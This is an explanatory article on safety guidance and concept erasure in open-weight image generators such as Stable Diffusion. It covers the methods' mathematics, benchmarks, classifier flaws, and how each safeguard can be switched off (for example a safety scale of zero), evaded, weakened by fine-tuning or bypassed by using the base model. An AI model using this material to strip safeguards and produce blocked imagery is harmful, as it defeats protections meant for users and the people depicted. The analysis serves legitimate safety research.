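# How removable are safety guidance and concept erasure in open-weight image generators?

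## What are the two kinds of safety measure, and what counts as removing one?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, is the best-known diffusion model, a type that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image is left. Its makers published the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. That makes it a released model, usually called "open-weight". Other generators are available only as a hosted service, where the model runs on the provider's machines and users reach it through prompts and the settings the provider exposes.

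Developers want to stop image generators from producing some pictures, such as pornography, gore or imitations of a living painter's work. They can steer each run away from the unwanted content without changing the weights, or they can change the weights so that the model stops producing it. How removable either measure is depends on who is trying to remove it and what counts as removal.

### The parts, and which of them are code

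Hugging Face, which hosts many of the released models, lists four components in its *Quickstart* guide. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A denoiser (a U-Net or, in newer models, a diffusion transformer) takes the embeddings and a noisy image and predicts which part of the image is noise. The denoiser works on latents, a compressed version of the image, so a decoder turns the finished latents back into pixels. A scheduler sets how much of the predicted noise to remove at each step. A sampling loop runs the denoiser and scheduler repeatedly, around fifty times in the models of 2022.

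The text encoder, the denoiser and the decoder are files of weights. The scheduler and the loop are code, plus a small settings file. Hugging Face keeps each component in its own folder, and according to its older documentation, users can easily swap one scheduler for another. Anyone who downloads a released model gets three trained networks, which are expensive to make, and a short program for running them, which a competent programmer can edit or rewrite. The downloader can therefore remove anything in that program, including a safety measure.

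### Classifier-free guidance

To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, the loop usually applies classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced as a replacement for an older method that needed a separate image classifier. During training they blanked out the conditioning information (for a text-to-image model, the prompt) on a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. At each sampling step the loop then computes both predictions and combines them:

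g = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here z is the noisy latents at the current step and c is the embedding of the prompt. The denoiser predicts the noise ε(z, c) when it has the prompt and ε(z) when the prompt is empty, so the bracket is the difference the prompt makes. The guidance scale s multiplies that difference, and g is the prediction the loop uses. When s is 0, the prompt has no effect. When s is 1, g equals the prompted prediction, and when s is above 1, g goes beyond it. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight w, where s = 1 + w.) The overview *Generative Models* (2026) explains that samples match the prompt better at a high setting but vary less.

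The safety use becomes obvious after a little rearranging:

g = s · ε(z, c) − (s − 1) · ε(z)

With s at 7, the loop takes seven times the prompted prediction and subtracts six times the unprompted one. A negative prompt is a text, such as "blood", whose prediction replaces the unprompted one. Because that prediction is subtracted, sampling moves away from what the text describes. Safe Latent Diffusion, a related but more selective method, keeps the unprompted prediction and adds a third one for the unwanted content.

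This all assumes that the loop uses classifier-free guidance, which not every current model does by default. The experiments in *SafeRoPE* (2026) sample a rectified-flow transformer, a newer type of model, without it unless otherwise noted. Without this guidance, the loop has no existing subtraction for safety guidance to reuse, and a provider who wants one must run the denoiser a second time at every step.

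### Where the safeguard sits

Guidance-based safety uses the sampling loop to steer the model as it generates an image, leaving the weights unchanged. Weight-based safety changes the model's weights. Its main form is concept erasure, which is meant to stop the model from generating a named concept. The base model is the generator before any safety measure was added.

One can tell the two kinds apart by copying only the weight files to a clean computer and running them with a sampling loop written by someone else. If the safeguard is still there, it is weight-based.

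The classification doesn't depend on how the developer made the safeguard. Erased Stable Diffusion, for example, uses the guidance formula to work out what the model should learn, but it produces a new set of weights, so it belongs with the weight-based methods. The literature uses the terms more loosely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) also counts sampling-time steering as concept erasure, which is reasonable when studying what a user sees but unhelpful for determining what a downloader can remove.

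The LoRA adapter is an awkward case. It is a small set of added low-rank weights that changes a model's behaviour and can be shared as a separate file. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) devised the method for language models in *LoRA*. They froze each original weight matrix W and trained only an addition to it, BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-4 addition has 8,000 numbers, while a full update has a million. For GPT-3, the stored file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can load BA alongside W or merge it into W, and anyone who has the adapter file can subtract it again.

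Several erasure methods in Kim and Qi's survey work through adapters. Such an erasure counts as weight-based only if the developer merges the adapter into the base model's weights and withholds the original model. If the developer instead ships the adapter as a separate file next to the base model, users can undo the erasure by leaving the file out.

### Four ways to lose a safeguard

People use "removed the safety from a model" to describe quite different events, and testing one gives little information about the others.

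The crudest way to remove a safety measure is to switch it off, by deleting the step from the code or setting its strength to zero. This works on guidance and on the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion, a classifier that inspects the finished picture and withholds it if it looks indecent. It doesn't work on an erasure merged into the weights, because there is no separate step to delete. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues gave the image site Lexica some examples that they knew the checker would withhold, and the site generated the pictures, apparently without restriction. That was one site at one time, but sites have an obvious incentive to switch the checker off.

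Evasion leaves the safeguard in place, still working on ordinary inputs, and gets past it with an unusual one. A systematic search for such an input, without changing the weights, is called concept inversion. The input may be odd wording that anyone could type, or a set of embeddings that no text produces, which requires more access than a prompt box gives. Kim and Qi sort these attacks by whether the attacker needs access to the denoiser's internals. They call such access rare in practice, which is true for hosted services, but everyone who downloads a released model has it.

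Refitting, the further training of a released model, can also weaken safeguards, whether or not anyone means to restore erased content. The unintended return of an erased concept after training on other material is called concept resurgence. Since it happens without anyone trying to cause it, licence conditions and users' good intentions don't prevent it.

A person can also sidestep a safeguard by using another copy of the model that never had it. Benchmarks don't detect this because they test the erased file, which is unchanged. If the base model is free to download, erasure protects only against people who don't look for that model. The person has to use a different model altogether if the developer erased the concept before the first release and kept the base model private.

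Which of these matters depends on who is using the model, and three kinds of user cover most cases. The hosted user sees a prompt box and perhaps a few settings. The downstream developer downloads a released model and fine-tunes it for an innocent purpose, such as product photographs or a children's picture book. The determined holder of the weights wants the blocked content and will spend time getting it.

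| | Hosted user | Downstream developer | Determined holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Only if the provider exposes the setting | Guidance: yes, even by accident, if a new sampling loop omits it. Merged erasure: no switch | Guidance: yes. Merged erasure: no switch |
| Evasion | Yes, with words alone | Able to, with no reason to | Yes, with words or through the model's internals |
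| Refitting | No, unless the service offers fine-tuning | Yes, perhaps without noticing | Yes, on purpose |
| Another copy | Only by leaving the service | Yes, if the base model is public | Yes, if the base model is public |

Discussions of open weights tend to focus on the determined person and overlook the developer, in the middle column. A safeguard that a determined person can remove may still be worth having if it survives the developer, whose model then goes on to users who never think about safety. The determined person, in the right-hand column, can also affect people in the other columns. If the removal fits in an adapter file, one person can do it once and share the file. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of ready-made adapters are publicly available, on sharing sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face.

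### How researchers measure a safeguard

The standard test set is I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which Schramowski and colleagues published with Safe Latent Diffusion. It contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion. The researchers searched Lexica for 26 keywords and phrases in seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images, illegal activity), took up to 250 prompts for each, and removed duplicates. Lexica matches keywords to images rather than to prompt text, so many of the prompts look harmless. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, which is a good reason not to rely on lists of forbidden words. Because the users wrote these prompts before the safeguard existed, they were not trying to defeat it. A low score on I2P is therefore evidence about ordinary use and has almost no bearing on evasion.

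Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, or about 47,000 for one full run. That is too many to check by hand, so they used two classifiers. NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Q16 covers most other inappropriate content. It uses CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a shared space, to check whether an image lies closer to a learned "negative" text embedding or to a "positive" one. They counted an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it.

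Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled about 10,000 images by hand for *UnsafeBench* and tested the common classifiers on them. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that are flagged. NudeNet scored 0.650 on real photographs and 0.596 on AI-generated pictures. Q16 ranged from 0.475 for harassment to 0.784 for shocking images, and the two together reached 0.665 over the categories they cover. These scores are mediocre for tools that a whole literature relies on. The human labels are also uncertain, because the labellers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

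The errors can push measured rates up or down. For hateful images, Qu and colleagues put Q16's false positive rate at 16.6% and its false negative rate at 30.6%. If those rates carried over to another generator's output, which they may not, a model that made no hateful images would still appear to make them 17% of the time. A safeguard that cut the true rate from 40% to 20% would appear to cut it from 38% to 27%. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge a similar floor in their own measurements, and estimate that the combined classifiers wrongly flag roughly 9% of images overall.

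In any safety test, the pattern of false negatives is arguably more worrying than their average rate. Qu and colleagues found that NudeNet and similar detectors often miss nudity in a painterly style. A safeguard could therefore improve its score by making pictures more painterly without reducing the nudity in them.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses one version of NudeNet with four body-part labels for one benchmark and a later version with six labels for three others, and sets the confidence threshold at 0.45 for one generator and 0.6 for another, each time to match earlier work. *SafeRoPE* sets the threshold at 0.65. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. Each choice is defensible and consistent within its own table, but nudity rates from different papers don't measure the same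 quantity.

For an erased object, such as a church or a breed of dog, the usual measure is classification accuracy. Researchers prompt the model with "a photo of" the object and run a pre-trained image classifier on the results. The score is the share of pictures classified as that object. Kim and Qi call this the "erasure success rate", although a lower figure means a more successful erasure. Researchers also measure accuracy on objects that were not erased, where a low score indicates collateral damage. The weakness is again the classifier, which can fail to recognise a distorted church that any person would recognise, so the erasure is counted as successful even though the church is still in the picture.

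## How does safety guidance work, and what can a user switch off?

The simplest guidance-based safety measure is a negative prompt, such as "nudity, blood", that the developer writes in place of the user, so that the loop pushes every picture away from those things. With u for the embedding of the unwanted text, the rule for classifier-free guidance becomes

g = ε(z, u) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, u)]

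This adds no computation, since the loop still runs the denoiser twice per step. But the push acts on every part of every picture, even pictures that would never have contained nudity or blood. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) write in *Concept Removal Guidance* that a fixed push distorts harmless details when the unwanted concept is absent, and is often too weak against prompts written to defeat it. A stronger push works better against those prompts but makes the distortion worse.

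A safety negative prompt also prevents users from writing their own negative prompts, which they use for ordinary purposes such as keeping stray lettering out of a picture. Schramowski and colleagues object to it partly for that reason. If a provider does let users write negative prompts, whatever they type may replace the safety text.

### Safe Latent Diffusion, step by step

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the negative prompt free and tries to steer the image only where it is heading towards unwanted content. The loop computes a third noise prediction, ε(z, u), from a text that describes that content. Schramowski and colleagues used a single list of twenty terms, from "hate" to "cruelty", taken from the content policies of services such as DALL-E. The third prediction adds about 50% to the computation in each step.

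The loop then compares predictions value by value. The latents for a 512-pixel picture in Stable Diffusion hold 16,384 numbers, and SLD makes a separate decision for each. It subtracts the unsafe prediction from the prompted one and checks the result against a threshold λ:

- If ε(z, c) − ε(z, u) is below λ, the safeguard acts on that number.
- Otherwise the safeguard leaves that number alone.

The strength of the push depends on the safety scale, k. SLD multiplies the same difference by k, drops the sign, and caps the result at 1. The outcome is a multiplier μ between 0 and 1, which sets the size of the safety term γ:

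μ = min(1, |φ|), with φ = k · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, u)]

γ = μ · [ε(z, u) − ε(z)]

g = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z) − γ]

The last line is ordinary classifier-free guidance with γ subtracted inside the bracket.

SLD can leave safety guidance off during the first few sampling steps, which fix a picture's composition. The number of these steps is called the warm-up, and a longer warm-up confines the changes to finer details. SLD also uses momentum to handle unwanted content that takes up much of the picture. It keeps a running average ν of past safety terms and adds a share m of it to γ, so the push grows wherever its direction stays the same. The average builds up during the warm-up, but SLD doesn't apply it until the warm-up ends. With m at 0.5 and a push that never changes direction, γ approaches twice its original size.

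### A worked example, and a misprint

This example uses one number in the latents, with a guidance scale of 7.5, an unprompted prediction of 0, a prompted prediction of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.01. It ignores momentum and assumes that the warm-up is over and the safety scale is 1,000.

| | Unsafe concept predicts 0.50 | Unsafe concept predicts 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | 7.5 × 0.40 = 3.0 | 7.5 × 0.40 = 3.0 |
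| Negative prompt | 0.50 + 7.5 × (0.40 − 0.50) = −0.25 | 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 2.35 |
| SLD | 7.5 × (0.40 − 0.50) = −0.75 | 7.5 × 0.40 = 3.0 |

SLD is designed to act selectively. In the first column the difference is −0.10, which is below the threshold, so SLD acts and reverses the direction. In the second column the difference is 0.30, so SLD does nothing, while the negative prompt still shifts the value from 3.0 to 2.35.

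With a safety scale of 1,000, any difference larger than 0.001 reaches the cap. The scale therefore mostly turns the guidance on or off, and the threshold is the main way to adjust it. Schramowski and colleagues call the threshold the most vital parameter.

The cap is worth checking because Schramowski and colleagues print the opposite. Their formula and the supplement's pseudo-code both have max(1, |φ|), which would make 1 the smallest multiplier instead of the largest. In the first column of the example, |φ| is 100, so the printed version would give 7.5 × (0.40 − 100 × 0.50), or −372. Noise predictions are mostly within a few units of zero, so a value that far out would ruin the picture.

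The intended formula is almost certainly min(1, |φ|), because the surrounding text describes a cap. Schramowski and colleagues say they clip the factor to avoid artifacts, and that a larger safety scale only increases how many values are "set to 1". *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) supports this reading, since it describes SLD's safety scale as always smaller than the initial guidance scale, which is impossible with max.

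SLD does apply guidance selectively, but its threshold test is much rougher for any single number than the summary in *SP-Guard* (2025) suggests. *SP-Guard* describes SLD as strengthening the guidance when generation is heading close to an unsafe concept and otherwise turning it off. However, the test keeps the sign of the difference between the prompted and unsafe predictions. If the signs in the first column are flipped, the prompted prediction is −0.40 and the unsafe one is −0.50. The prompt is heading for the unsafe concept exactly as before, but the difference is now +0.10, above the threshold, so SLD leaves the value at −3.0. This can't be rare, because noise predictions are negative about as often as positive.

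### Setting the safety scale to zero

If the safety scale k is 0, φ is 0 everywhere and so is μ. The running average starts at 0 and stays there, so γ is 0 at every step, which leaves ordinary classifier-free guidance. SLD doesn't change the model's weights, so the same prompt and starting noise produce the same picture as they would with the base model.

A user can switch off safety guidance without understanding the algebra. Hugging Face distributes an implementation, and its documentation page, *Safe Stable Diffusion*, lists the safety scale among the ordinary settings for each run, with a note that a value below 1 disables the guidance. The user can also read and edit the text that defines the unwanted content. These controls are deliberate. Schramowski and colleagues made the text adaptable in line with Stable Diffusion's policy of giving users as much transparency and control as possible.

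A hosted service has to control the safety guidance settings on its own servers. If its website passes users' values for these settings to the sampling loop, users can switch the safeguard off.

A downstream developer can remove SLD unintentionally by switching to a newer sampling loop for speed or compatibility. The same weights run in the standard loop, which omits SLD's third prediction and so saves about a third of the denoiser's work. Hugging Face has also deprecated its SLD implementation, so the code still runs, but the company no longer tests it or accepts changes to it.

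### What SLD achieved on its own benchmark

Schramowski and colleagues tested SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the I2P prompts. They defined four settings of increasing strength and, for comparison, also used the same twenty-term text as a negative prompt. FID, in the last column, measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum share | I2P images flagged as inappropriate | FID |
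|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | – | – | 0.39 | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 0.18 | – |
| SLD, weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 15.81 |
| SLD, medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 16.90 |
| SLD, strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 18.28 |
| SLD, maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 18.76 |

These results are from 2022 and 2023, on a model of that time, and may not hold for current models. But they show that safety guidance in the sampling loop can, without any training, remove most of what the classifiers flag.

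The authors conclude that negative prompting mitigates less than SLD, but this is true only of SLD's two stronger settings. At the medium setting, the default in Hugging Face's implementation, the flagged rate is 0.19, against 0.18 for the negative prompt, and the weak setting does clearly worse. At medium strength, SLD suppresses about as much as the negative prompt and interferes less with pictures that didn't need it. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* gives some support for the claim of less interference. At low safety levels, SLD with a low threshold achieved better FID scores than rival methods, which the paper tentatively attributes to the value-by-value scaling.

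At the maximum setting, safety guidance loses most of its selectivity. The threshold of 1.0 applies the guidance to almost every value, which makes the formula very close to a negative prompt. Schramowski and colleagues noticed that the two often change pictures by similar amounts. The maximum setting still produces half the share of flagged images, 0.09 compared with 0.18 for a negative prompt. Momentum is a likely reason, since it can double the strength of the guidance.

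The 0.09 figure is about the same as the classifiers' false positive rate, and the authors assume that most of the pictures still flagged at the maximum setting are harmless. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 9% of harmless pictures and missed no harmful ones, the true rates would be about 33% without a safeguard, 10% with the negative prompt and close to zero at the maximum setting. But Qu and colleagues found that the classifiers do miss some harmful pictures, so the data don't support an estimate of close to zero.

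Some prompts also give much worse results than the average. The authors estimate that if someone runs 25 of these prompts without a safeguard, the worst will be expected to give 96% inappropriate pictures. At the maximum setting, the expected figure for the worst prompt is still 60%, although false positives inflate it more than they inflate the average. Results also vary by category. The flagged share fell from 0.35 to 0.06 for sexual content and from 0.43 to 0.14 for violence.

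Schramowski and colleagues ran an experiment that matters more for everyday use than the benchmark does, because its prompts didn't ask for nudity. They gave the model the names of 50 countries, each followed by the word "body", and made 100 pictures per country. Without a safeguard, an average of 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, and over 75% did for Japan. SLD's strong setting reduced the average to 9.25% and Japan's share to 12.0%. The safeguard is useful here to people who could remove it but don't want to. It didn't eliminate the bias, though, as the countries with the most nudity before still tended to have the most afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.52).

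### What it does to the pictures

The paper's abstract claims that safety guidance has no adverse effect on overall image quality. However, FID scores, where lower is better, rise by 30% from no safeguard to the maximum setting, which seems to conflict with that claim. The authors respond that FID doesn't always match what people prefer, and they ran a user study to measure those preferences.

They made ten pictures for each of the 200 prompts in DrawBench, a general-purpose test set, with and without SLD. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw the pictures in pairs and chose the one of higher quality or said they had no preference. In a second study, workers chose the picture that better matched the caption. Three workers judged each pair. Depending on the setting, 62% to 64% of judgements rated the SLD picture as equal or better in quality, and 59% to 61% rated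 it as equal or better in matching the text.

The authors read this as a slight preference for SLD, but the headline figures don't establish one. They count indifferent answers in SLD's favour, so workers choosing among the three answers at random would have reached 67%. The breakdown in the supplement is more favourable to SLD, because workers moved from indifference towards preferring the quality of its pictures as the guidance got stronger. The authors suspect that the pictures had become more cheerful, with happy pets for instance. If so, the safeguard was changing harmless pictures in a way that workers liked but that would be less suitable for an illustrator who wanted a sad dog.

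Later measurements are less favorable to SLD. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared each method's pictures for ordinary captions with those of the unguarded model. The distance was 11.09 for SLD's weak setting and 18.46 for its maximum. Pictures also matched their captions less closely as the strength rose, with a CLIP score of 0.268 without a safeguard and 0.244 at the maximum.

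### The case for a safeguard that users can adjust

Schramowski and colleagues don't regard the adjustable settings as a weakness, because they think what counts as inappropriate depends on the person, the culture and the purpose. The weak setting may suppress nudity in plainly pornographic pictures but leave it in oil paintings. A professional artist may find that acceptable, but it is a problem when the user is a four-year-old child, to take the paper's example. At the medium setting a nude figure tends to be shown in a bikini, and at the stronger settings in something closer to a dress. For children the authors suggest using both the maximum setting and the safety checker.

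This is a good argument, and it doesn't easily extend to weight-based safety, because a developer who merges an erasure into the weights makes one choice for everybody. But it depends on someone responsible controlling the setting. A school that runs an image service for its pupils can choose the maximum setting and keep it, but a pupil who runs the released model at home chooses the setting themselves.

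The Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) paper describes two other risks. Similar techniques could be used to censor a model, so the paper calls for anyone who uses SLD to state openly what it suppresses. Hugging Face's implementation helps with this by returning the active safety text with each image. Someone could also reverse the direction of the guidance to build a model that produces mainly inappropriate content. This is possible because SLD relies on what the model has already learned about the unwanted concept, and guidance that can steer away from that concept can also steer toward it.

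Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate material from the training data, because SLD relies on the model having learned something about the content it is meant to avoid. They accept further curation where the risks can't be reliably controlled in another way. This reliance is a drawback for a released model, since guidance works best when the model has learned the unwanted content well, and a user who switches the guidance off is left with that same model.

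### The output checker that a public site seemed to have dropped

There is some evidence that people switch off safety measures. Schramowski and colleagues found pictures on the site Lexica that the safety checker should have withheld, and took them as a sign of "an interest in deactivating this safety measure". They inferred this from the pictures, not the site's code, so the checker may have been modified instead. Their supplement includes the site's results for "Japanese body" as an example of how a public application can spread the bias they had measured, even though Stable Diffusion's creators advised using the model only for research.

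They declined to use the checker in their own evaluation because its false positive rate was too high for their purpose, although they thought it suitable for warning users and holding back doubtful pictures. The same problem could lead a site to remove the checker without any bad intent, because users will complain if it keeps withholding harmless pictures, and removing it is the quickest way to stop the complaints. SLD avoids some of these complaints by returning a changed picture where the checker returns none, but it still takes computing time, and a site is just as free to leave it out.

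### What the guidance methods of 2026 improve

Newer methods keep the basic idea of steering during sampling, and try to decide better when, where and how hard to steer. Choi and colleagues replace SLD's value-by-value test with an estimate of how strongly the unwanted concept is present in the picture as a whole. At each step they compare two squared distances:

‖ε(z, c) − ε(z)‖² − ‖ε(z, c) − ε(z, u)‖²

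The result is large when the prompt has a strong effect and that effect resembles the unwanted concept. For the single number in the worked example, it is 0.15 when the unsafe concept predicts 0.50 and 0.07 when it predicts 0.10. Flipping all the signs changes neither figure, so this method avoids the quirk in SLD's test. The method adds up this evidence over the steps so far, together with a forecast of the finished picture. If the total stays under a threshold, the loop uses the prompted prediction unchanged. If it goes over, the method calculates the smallest correction that would return the estimate to the threshold, and in practice applies a somewhat larger one.

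Kil and colleagues also intervene only when they detect a warning sign, which in their method is the prompted direction and the unsafe direction pointing the same way. They then locate the affected image regions and steer each one towards a safe counterpart, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". They split each broad category into narrower ones, so that blood and weapons, for example, get separate corrections.

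They tested the method on four sets of prompts that other researchers had built to get nudity past safeguards. A vision-language model judged the pictures, counting partial nudity as safe but not pictures that had lost their subject. The new method's safety rates were between 84% and 97%, against 49% to 87% for SLD's maximum setting. On ordinary captions, the new method also stayed closer to the unguarded model, with a distance of 6.31 against SLD's 18.46. SLD's weak and medium settings did worse than no safeguard on two of the four sets. On one of these, 46% of the unguarded model's pictures were safe, against 22% with the weak setting.

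SLD looks much less effective on I2P when scored by the same judge than it did in the 2023 results. Kil and colleagues tested the 60 prompts in each category that Q16 had rated worst. The average safety rate was 35.0% without a safeguard, 39.5% with SLD at its maximum setting and 73.6% with their own method. Part of the gap from the 2023 results comes from the harder prompts, and part from the rule about lost subjects, since the older classifiers often rate a ruined picture as safe. The new judge's scores are also open to question, since it agreed with human raters on 82.6% of pictures overall but on only 70% for harassment.

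*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a controller to SLD. At each step the controller applies a direct correction, a gentler one that protects the harmless part of the prompt, or no additional correction. On three sets of attack prompts, it cut the success rate against SLD from 48% to 9%, from 63% to 6% and from 88% to 17%. It also reduced SLD's damage to ordinary pictures, but didn't eliminate it. FID was 25.04 without a safeguard, 36.47 with SLD and 32.68 with the controller added, while pictures matched their prompts slightly less well than with SLD alone. These figures aren't comparable with those of Kil and colleagues, even where the prompts come from the same collection. On one such collection, Kil and colleagues judged 64% of the unguarded model's pictures safe, while *Decoupled Safety Control* counted 81% of attacks as successful.

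SLD's single list of twenty terms creates a further problem. *When Safety Collides* (2026) finds that the safety directions for different kinds of harm diverge, so they can conflict when combined into one, and proposes guidance that adapts to the conflict. Kil and colleagues found mixed evidence of this in SLD when they suppressed all seven I2P categories at once. Its average safety rate rose from 39.5% to 44.3%, but its safety rates for sexual content and violence fell.

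These methods are useful to a hosted service, where an attacker writes the prompts and the provider runs the sampler, but none is designed to withstand a user who controls the sampler. Choi and colleagues, Kil and colleagues and *Decoupled Safety Control* all test against prompts while the safeguard is running. In each method, the correction is a separate term with a multiplier, and setting the multiplier to zero removes the correction, as in SLD. Kil and colleagues count it as an advantage that users can add and remove entries in the sets of examples that define what the method suppresses. This lets a provider adapt the safeguard to its customers, but it also lets anyone who has downloaded the model empty the sets.

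## How does concept erasure put safety into the weights?

In concept erasure, the developer trains the model until it steers away from the unwanted concept by itself, in any ordinary sampling loop. This is meant to leave no safety setting for a user to switch off.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which much of the later work builds on. Because the developer supplies the concept's name and no pictures, ESD needed much less compute than retraining on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

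### How ESD trains the model

ESD starts with two identical copies of the denoiser. The developer freezes one and trains the other. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The trained copy begins generating a picture from the concept's name, such as "nudity", and stops partway, which gives noisy latents z.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in z twice, once with the name c as the prompt and once with an empty prompt.
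3. The training code combines these two predictions into a target.
4. The training code adjusts the trained copy's weights so that its own prediction for c moves closer to the target, as measured by the squared difference.

With ε₀ for the frozen copy's predictions and η for the strength of the erasure, the target is

target = ε₀(z) − η · [ε₀(z, c) − ε₀(z)]

After 1,000 rounds the developer discards the frozen copy and releases the trained one.

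ESD's training target is the classifier-free guidance formula with the guidance scale s set to −η. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) computes a push away from the concept at every step of generating every image, whereas ESD computes such a push during training and teaches the model to reproduce it. Gandikota and colleagues describe this on their project page as using the ideas of classifier-free guidance "at training time rather than inference".

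The formula comes from dividing the base model's probability for a picture x by P(c|x)^η, where P(c|x) is the probability that x shows the concept c. This makes a picture less likely the more recognisable the concept is in it. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and taking the gradient then gives the target above, because a noise prediction corresponds to the gradient of a log-probability.

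Suppose that, for one number in the latents, the base model predicts 0 without a prompt and 0.50 when prompted with the concept, and that the strength is 1. The training target is then 0 − 1 × (0.50 − 0) = −0.50. If training succeeds and the unprompted prediction stays at 0, a user who types the concept's name at a guidance scale of 7.5 gets 7.5 × (−0.50) = −3.75 instead of the base model's +3.75. The sampling loop is standard and contains no safety term.

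One of the paper's experiments suggests that the safety signal loses little of its effect when it is moved into the weights. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase the same twenty terms that SLD uses, then ran the I2P prompts. The share of flagged pictures, averaged over the seven categories, was 0.19, the same as for SLD at its medium setting. ESD did much better than SLD on shocking images (0.16 against 0.30) but slightly worse on sexual content (0.17 against 0.14).

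### What the loss leaves open

The loss compares predictions only for the concept's name, on latents the model produces while generating images of that concept. It has no term for paraphrases, embeddings that no text produces, or unrelated prompts. The model's behaviour on those inputs still changes because the same weights process every input, but the loss doesn't control how.

Gandikota and colleagues tested whether erasing a description of the Eiffel Tower also erases the tower when it is named. They made five erased models, each from a description such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then prompted them with the tower's actual name. The base model drew the tower in 79 of 100 pictures, and the erased models drew it in 38 on average. The drop supports their conclusion that ESD responds to meaning instead of overfitting to particular words, but the erased models still drew the tower about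 half as often as the base model. An erasure that only partly carries over to a plain synonym is unlikely to cover every unusual input.

The loss also doesn't specify what should replace the concept. A target of −0.50 only means "away from nudity". *All but One* (2023) finds that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated and to disturb the layout of other pictures.

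Other methods therefore train the model to treat the concept's name as an empty prompt or as a harmless substitute, usually a broader category, so that "Van Gogh" gives the prediction for "painting". In the example, if "painting" predicts 0.20, the target becomes 0.20 instead of −0.50. This gives more natural pictures, but *All but One* notes that using a broader substitute can also affect nearby concepts.

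### Which weights to change

The denoiser in the early Stable Diffusion models receives the prompt through its cross-attention layers. Its other layers, including the self-attention layers that relate parts of the picture to each other, don't use the prompt directly. ESD has one version that changes the cross-attention layers and another that changes the other layers.

ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so the erasure depends mostly on the prompt naming the concept. This suits erasing an artist's style, because the developer wants to block one name without degrading the styles of similar painters. ESD-u trains everything in the denoiser except the cross-attention layers, and its erasure applies more widely. This suits erasing nudity, which often appears in images whose prompts never mention it. With "nudity" erased at a strength of 3, the share of images flagged on sexual I2P prompts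 fell from 0.35 to 0.23 with ESD-x and to 0.12 with ESD-u.

For styles, Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 people to compare pictures with five real works by an artist and rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the artist had made each one. The base model's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by a similar artist (3.16). ESD-x reduced the rating to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for SLD and 2.22 for a negative prompt. When a different artist had been erased, ESD-x pictures were still rated 2.92, higher than with either guidance method. At least for named styles, erasure removed the target more thoroughly than the guidance methods of the time and affected other styles less, although the study was small, with 13 raters and five artists.

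### Rewriting the text pathway by formula

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the text pathway without training, and an edit takes less than a minute (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*).

Each cross-attention layer multiplies a word's embedding c by two matrices. One gives a key, which determines which parts of the picture respond to the word, and the other gives a value, which is the information those parts receive. UCE replaces each old matrix V with a new one, W, that minimises

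Σ ‖W·c − V·c′‖² + Σ ‖W·p − V·p‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase, and c′ is the substitute for each, which might be "art" for an artist and is the empty prompt for nudity. The second sum runs over concepts p that the developer wants to keep. Since this is a least-squares problem, ordinary matrix algebra gives the best W directly.

A matrix with one row and two columns can show how UCE works. Let V be (5, 2), and let the concept to erase have the embedding (1, 0), so its value is 5. Its substitute has the value 1. A concept to keep has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so its value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. UCE can replace V with (1, 5), which gives exactly 1 for the erased concept and still gives 4.6 for the kept one. But UCE protects only the concepts the developer lists, and others may shift. For example, a forgotten concept at (0, 1) moves from 2 to 5.

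In practice, the shifts were small for modest edits. When the researchers used UCE to erase ten everyday object classes one at a time, with no list of concepts to keep, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures, against 12.6% for ESD-u. Accuracy on the other objects was 79.8% with UCE and 63.2% with ESD-u, against 78.2% for the base model.

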